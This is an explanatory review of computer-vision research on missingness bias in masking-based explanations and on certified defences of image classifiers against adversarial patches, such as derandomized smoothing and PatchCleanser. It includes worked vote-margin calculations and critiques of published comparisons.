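When 16 × 16 patches were removed at random, accuracy averaged over all amounts of removal was 58% with layer masking, 24% with grey and 18% with black. Vision transformers were still more robust. With black and grey, removing random patches lowered accuracy more than removing the most salient ones first, probably because salient patches tend to be next to each other, so blanking them out creates a less maze-like pattern.

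Layer masking also produced better LIME explanations. When Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 patches that each explanation ranked highest, accuracy on 512 images fell to 70% for explanations made with black filler, 61% with grey and 33% with layer masking. So the ablation test can distinguish between explanations on a ResNet, at least when the filler is grey and the explanations differ this much.

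They also found that the shape of a mask can cause bias, which changing the colour cannot fix. If a tool blacks out a pair of sunglasses along their outline, the black shape still looks like sunglasses. To measure this, they compared masks that followed the object with masks cut into four pieces and rearranged. With black and grey fillers, the network still recognised objects such as sunglasses and obelisks surprisingly often from the intact outline. A developer could wrongly conclude that the network had recognised them from the background. Layer masking reduced this effect. Training with grey patches did not remove it, because it teaches a network to tolerate the colour but not to ignore the shape.

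### Correcting the output instead

Wong continued to work on the problem at the University of Pennsylvania, where he supervised Shailesh Sridhar's master's thesis on controlling for missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, then questioned whether a cure requires a different architecture or retraining. Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adds a small linear layer after its class scores z:

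corrected scores = Wz + b

They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's original prediction for the full input. This problem is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck at a false optimum. They recommend separate corrections for different amounts of masking, because the bias grows as more of the input is masked.

Blacking out patches can also affect vision transformers. In one of their examples, a transformer fine-tuned on brain scans correctly predicted a tumour, then switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. Some shift towards "healthy" is reasonable if masking hides the tumour, but the shift persisted when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, unmasked.

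Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often each class is predicted before and after masking:

bias = Σ q(c) log(q(c)/p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of full images that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of masked ones. On one of three sets of medical images, the bias was 0.170 without correction. Having the transformer ignore masked patches, as Jain and colleagues had proposed, reduced it to 0.150, and MCal reduced it to 0.009. For two equally common classes, a bias of 0.170 would mean that masking shifted predictions from 50/50 to about 78/22, and 0.009 would mean a shift to about 57/43. Retraining did better than MCal on the brain scans.

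The small effect of ignoring patches challenges the 2022 paper, which found that doing so almost eliminated the shift on ImageNet. But a model could get a perfect score of zero on this measure by ignoring the image and assigning classes at random in the right proportions. MCal also learns to restore the original prediction even when masking has removed the evidence for it, which could hide the effect that LIME is meant to detect. Sridhar and colleagues found that, after calibration, the patches LIME ranked highest on brain scans better preserved the model's confidence. That test favours MCal too, since MCal is trained to preserve predictions on masked images.

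W has one entry for every pair of classes, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require a million entries. Sridhar and colleagues warn that the correction can overfit when there are many classes, and suggest using simpler forms of W in those cases.

### Why no filler is neutral

The choice of filler also affects which explanation methods look best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, used a version of the ablation test to compare more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, and the ranking changed with the filler. It also changed on vision transformers.

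They proved that this happens even in a linear model, where the score is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ. Setting xᵢ to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, so the best explanation ranks inputs by wᵢxᵢ. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by wᵢ/2 on average, so the best explanation ranks them by wᵢ alone. If one input has weight 3 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 5, the second ranks higher with the zero filler (5 against 3), but the first ranks higher with noise. Neither ranking is wrong, because they measure the effects of different changes to the input.

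None of the 11 fillers tested as replacements for the blanked-out pixels both removed the information and kept the image similar to those the network was trained on. Painting in realistic content with a generative model doesn't solve the problem either. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the tool removes the snow, the generative model is likely to paint more snow. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image for each network that brings all its deep features close to zero, so the output depends almost entirely on the constants in the decision layer. This balanced the two goals better, but the filler has to be computed separately for every model.

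*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) accepts that missingness bias is hard to eliminate in convolutional networks and suggests that a wider variety of test cases would cancel it out. This seems doubtful, because averaging over more test cases removes random errors, but the errors Jain and colleagues found consistently favour the same few classes.

Other researchers have adopted token dropping. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses it to find irrelevant cues that a model has learned to depend on. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies a similar method to models that answer questions about images, blocking attention to removed tokens on the grounds that even black pixels carry information. In these models, an image encoder usually mixes information between patches first, so the remaining tokens may still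 contain information about a removed patch.

Even perfectly removing pixels may not remove the concept they showed. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found signs that image encoders infer an erased concept from its surroundings. If an encoder can infer a deer from the forest around it, erasing the deer measures how much the model relies on those pixels but not how much it relies on the concept of a deer.

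## Guaranteed resistance to adversarial patches

In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker can choose every pixel in one small region anywhere in the image, much as someone might by putting a sticker on a road sign. Researchers have fooled vision systems with patches on stickers, glasses and clothing. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite a patch covering about 2% of the image that cut a network's ImageNet accuracy to 0%. Salman and colleagues easily broke both ordinary vision transformers and ordinary convolutional networks with simple patch attacks.

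Developers could test the early defences only against attacks they already knew. One defence, which smoothed out abrupt changes in the image, had the best reported results on ImageNet until Chiang and colleagues designed an attack that reduced its accuracy to 14%. Wong points out that the attacker has the advantage in such contests, because the defender has to withstand every altered image and the attacker needs only one that works. A certified defence removes this advantage by proving that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer for a given image. Chiang and colleagues also built the first certified patch defence, but training it took too much computation for anything beyond small images.

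### Voting by narrow strips

Levine and Feizi found a method that works at the scale of ImageNet, called derandomized smoothing. It exploits the fact that a patch is small. If a classifier sees only a narrow strip of the image, the patch usually lies outside the strip and can't affect the result. The method has four steps:

1. Make one copy of the image for every horizontal position, masking everything except a vertical strip b pixels wide. A strip that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image w pixels wide gives w copies, called column ablations.
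2. Classify each copy with a network trained on such copies, the base classifier.
3. Count the results as votes and return the class with the most.
4. Certify the answer if its lead over the runner-up is too large for a patch to overturn.

The whole procedure is the smoothed classifier. Its certificate depends on how many strips a patch can touch. A patch m pixels wide whose left edge is at position i ends at i + m − 1. A strip that starts at position x overlaps it if x is anywhere from i − b + 1 to i + m − 1. The largest number of affected votes is therefore

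Δ = m + b − 1

All other copies are identical with and without the patch, so their votes stay the same. The answer c is certain to survive if

votes for c > votes for any other class + 2Δ

The factor of 2 is there because a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two.

ImageNet pictures are 224 pixels wide, so there are 224 votes. A 32 × 32 patch covers 2% of the picture, and with strips 19 pixels wide, it can touch at most Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. The lead must therefore exceed 100 votes. If the winner has 160 votes and the runner-up 40, an attacker who moves 50 votes still leaves the winner ahead by 110 to 90. If the count is 150 to 60, the same attack would make the winner lose by 110 to 100, so the method issues no certificate. There may still be no successful attack in that case, because the rule assumes that the attacker fully controls every strip the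 patch touches, even a strip that contains only one column of the patch's pixels.

Wider strips show the base classifier more of the object, but a patch can overlap more of them. With b = 37, Δ rises to 68 and the lead must exceed 136.

The word "derandomized" refers to an earlier defence by Levine and Feizi, which kept pixels scattered at random. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of the 784 pixels in a small image, so they could only sample some of them, and the guarantee held only with high probability. Scattered pixels are also more likely than a block to overlap a patch. On an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2 × 2 block. Strips produce so few copies that the method can classify them all and count the votes exactly. On CIFAR-10, exact counting alone raised certified accuracy by about seven points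 over sampling.

Such a defence has a standard accuracy, the share of unattacked images it classifies correctly, and a certified accuracy, the share it classifies correctly with a proof that no patch of a given size can change the answer. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi reached 44.6% standard accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. The certified figure is about the same as the broken defence's remaining 14% accuracy, but no later attack with a patch of that size can lower it.

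### Changing the network that votes

Salman and colleagues kept this certificate and replaced the base classifier with a vision transformer. The method depends on recognising an object from a narrow strip of the picture, and a 19-pixel strip shows only about 8% of it. They fine-tuned transformers and ResNets on such strips, and the small transformer, ViT-S, classified single strips up to 12 points more accurately than ResNet-50.

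They also reduced the computation needed for voting. A ResNet processes the full grid of pixels for every copy, so a smoothed ResNet-50 takes about 224 times as long as an ordinary one. A transformer can drop the masked tokens, and a 19-pixel strip usually touches only two of the 14 columns of patches, which leaves 28 of the 196 tokens. The computation in self-attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, while in the other layers it grows linearly.

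Finally, they tried using only every s-th strip. A stride of s = 10 leaves about 22 votes instead of 224. The table gives their ImageNet results, with certified accuracy for three patch sizes and the time to classify 1,024 images. ViT-B is a larger transformer with 86 million parameters.

| Model | Strip width, stride | Standard accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds |
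|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | – | 76.1% | – | – | – | 0.67 |
| Ordinary ViT-B | – | 81.8% | – | – | – | 0.95 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 19, 1 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-S | 19, 1 | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| Smoothed ViT-B | 19, 1 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-B | 37, 1 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 |
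| Smoothed ViT-B | 19, 10 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 |

The best earlier certified accuracy against 2% patches was 26.0%, from a defence called PatchGuard, which limits how much of the image each feature can depend on. A PatchGuard model set up for 2% patches certifies nothing against larger ones. With strips, a single model certifies predictions against patches of several sizes, and its certified accuracy falls gradually as the patch grows.

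The last row of the table has the same certified accuracy for 1% and 2% patches because of rounding. With a stride, a patch touches at most

Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉

strips, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 1% patch is 23 pixels wide, which gives 41/10, rounded up to 5. A 2% patch gives 50/10, also 5, so the same images pass. A 3% patch is 39 pixels wide and gives 57/10, rounded up to 6. (The published appendix has s where b should be in this formula. That version would make the 2% and 3% results equal instead, which does not match the table.) Rounding also explains why the stride costs nearly seven points against 1% patches but less than two against 2% patches. The best strip width can change as a result: at stride 10, 37-pixel strips certify 41.3% against 1% patches, more than the 36.9% from 19-pixel strips.

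### How fair the comparison is

Salman and colleagues strengthened the ResNet baseline. ResNets overfit badly when trained on strips, and using an earlier checkpoint improved certified accuracy by nearly ten points in the team's replication. They applied this early stopping to all their ResNet baselines, so the gap in the table is not due to a poorly tuned baseline.

However, the choice of training strips favours the transformer. The MIT group trained all the networks in the table on 19-pixel strips, a baseline width they chose based on Levine and Feizi's method. When Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 37-pixel strips, its certified accuracy against 2% patches rose from 18% to 27%. ViT-S gained only 1.3 points from other training widths. The transformer's lead over the ResNet therefore shrinks from 13 points to about six when each network uses its best width. That is still a clear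 advantage, and the difference in speed remains.

### A viable alternative to ordinary models?

Salman and colleagues conclude that their results establish certified models as a "viable alternative" to ordinary ones. The accuracy part of that claim depends on the ViT-B with 37-pixel strips, whose 73.2% is close to the 76.1% of an ordinary ResNet-50. However, a developer who can run a smoothed ViT-B can also run an ordinary one, which lacks the guarantee but is 8.6 points more accurate, at 81.8%.

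The claim about speed is based on a different model. The model with 73.2% standard accuracy takes 58.7 seconds per 1,024 images, about 60 times as long as an ordinary ViT-B, while the one that takes 3.2 seconds has 68.3% standard accuracy. In the paper's longer results table, a ViT-B with 37-pixel strips and a stride of 10 comes closer to combining speed with accuracy. It takes 5.9 seconds and has 72.6% standard accuracy and 36.1% certified accuracy against 2% patches.

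Even the best of these models leaves more than 60% of images without a certificate against 2% patches. It classifies many of those images correctly, but an attacker might be able to change the answer. Objects recognizable only by a small detail are a particular problem, because most strips miss it.

The guarantee also depends on the shape and number of patches. Strips run the full height of the image, so a certificate against a 32 × 32 patch also covers any change inside a vertical band 32 pixels wide, about 14% of the picture. A patch 5 pixels high and 100 wide takes up 1% of the picture but touches 118 strips, so the lead would have to exceed 236, which is impossible with 224 votes. Two 32-pixel patches in different places can touch 100 strips, so the lead would have to exceed 200. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises this objection for medical images, where artefacts can be irregular and occur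 in several places.

The guarantee covers only patches. Levine and Feizi tested their classifier on CIFAR-10 against small changes to every pixel, and it did somewhat worse than an undefended network. Salman and colleagues warn that a certificate may give users false confidence, because a stable prediction can be wrong.

In deployment, the true class is unknown, and the input may already contain a patch. But if the lead exceeds 2Δ on the received image, no change within a single patch can alter the prediction, including the change that would restore the original pixels. The classifier must therefore make the same prediction on the original image, although that prediction may be wrong. *MRCert* (2026) also addresses the problem of certifying inputs that an attacker has already patched, using a method based on masks.

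### Hiding the patch instead

A stronger defence was already public when the MIT preprint appeared in October 2021, though Salman and colleagues do not include it among their baselines. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover small parts of the image and leave the rest visible. They use a set of masks large enough that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch on an ImageNet picture, their formula gives 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels. The method, called double masking, works as follows:

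1. Classify the image under each mask. If all predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each prediction that differs from the majority. Keep its mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the new predictions agree with the differing one, return it.
3. If no differing prediction passes this test, return the majority class.

The certificate requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under every pair of masks, which guarantees that no patch can produce a wrong answer. Some mask hides the patch and gives the right class, so the predictions in step 1 can't all be wrong. A wrong prediction can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right class. If the right class is in the minority, it passes step 2, because its first mask already hides the patch and the prediction stays correct under any second mask.

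There are 666 mask combinations to check, counting each mask paired with itself, and a single mistake voids the certificate. This test is stricter than winning a vote by a wide margin, but each prediction is much easier because one mask hides about 8% of the image, whereas a column ablation leaves only about 8% visible. Any good image classifier can therefore be used.

Against 2% patches on ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a ViT-B reached 83.9% standard accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy. The same network without the defence had 84.8% standard accuracy, so the defence lowered it by less than one point. Xiang and colleagues' undefended ViT-B was three points more accurate than the MIT group's, but that difference can explain little of the 24-point gap in certified accuracy.

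PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per image in its main setting, against 4.74 for derandomized smoothing. With fewer masks, it took 0.08 seconds and still reached 44.3% certified accuracy. That made it about 60 times as fast as derandomized smoothing in the PatchCleanser group's tests. In the MIT group's tests, the strided ViT-B was about 47 times as fast as derandomized smoothing and reached 36.9% certified accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different batch sizes, but it gives no sign that strips have a speed advantage large enough to make up for their lower certified accuracy.

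PatchCleanser can handle patches of other shapes if its masks cover them. On 500 ImageNet images, it certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% against two such squares. The defender still has to set an upper limit on the size and number of patches in advance.

### Progress since PatchCleanser

Work on strips continued with *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, 2022), which raised standard accuracy on ImageNet to 78.58%, close to that of an ordinary ResNet-101. *ViP* improved certified accuracy by about two points over the best earlier method in its comparison, and added a guarantee that a system can detect two patches. Detection is a weaker goal than a correct answer, because an attacker can trigger the alarm every time and stop the system from answering.

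Most of the later progress builds on double masking. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies it to a network's intermediate features as well as to pixels, to help balance robustness, accuracy and computation. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps double masking and improves the classifier's training. Its method, Greedy Cutout, trains the classifier on partly covered images. On ImageNet, it reaches 82.4% standard accuracy and 64.9% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image.

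*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher 75.5%, with 84.5% standard accuracy and only one round of masking. Its masks overlap so that, wherever the patch is, six of them hide it. If the predictions disagree and one class occurs exactly six times, the method returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. The paper proves that the masks cover every patch position, but not that this rule withstands an attacker. Suppose the network gives the right class on the six masked copies that hide the patch, and the patch fools it on all the others except one. The right class then occurs seven times, so the majority rule applies and the answer is wrong. Without a proof that excludes such cases, the 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's guarantee. The saving in time is also doubtful, because by the paper's formula, its settings for 2% patches require 1,176 masked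 copies, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666.

High certified accuracy on ImageNet doesn't automatically carry over to road signs, the standard example of why patches are dangerous. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With one of the networks, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs.

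Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, especially near the centre. Certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, and standard accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The gain would be smaller from a realistic starting point, because Xiang and colleagues already fine-tuned their networks on partly covered images. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once and did not test physical stickers.

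Other work extends guarantees to tasks that need more than one label per image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) builds on double masking to protect classifiers that assign several labels to an image, and describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single labels. Certified defences also exist for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel.

Many defences for object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, are still supported by experiments rather than proofs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests such defences against attacks designed with full knowledge of how they work. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD withstood the attacks. PAD has no proof of robustness, though, so a stronger attack could still break it.
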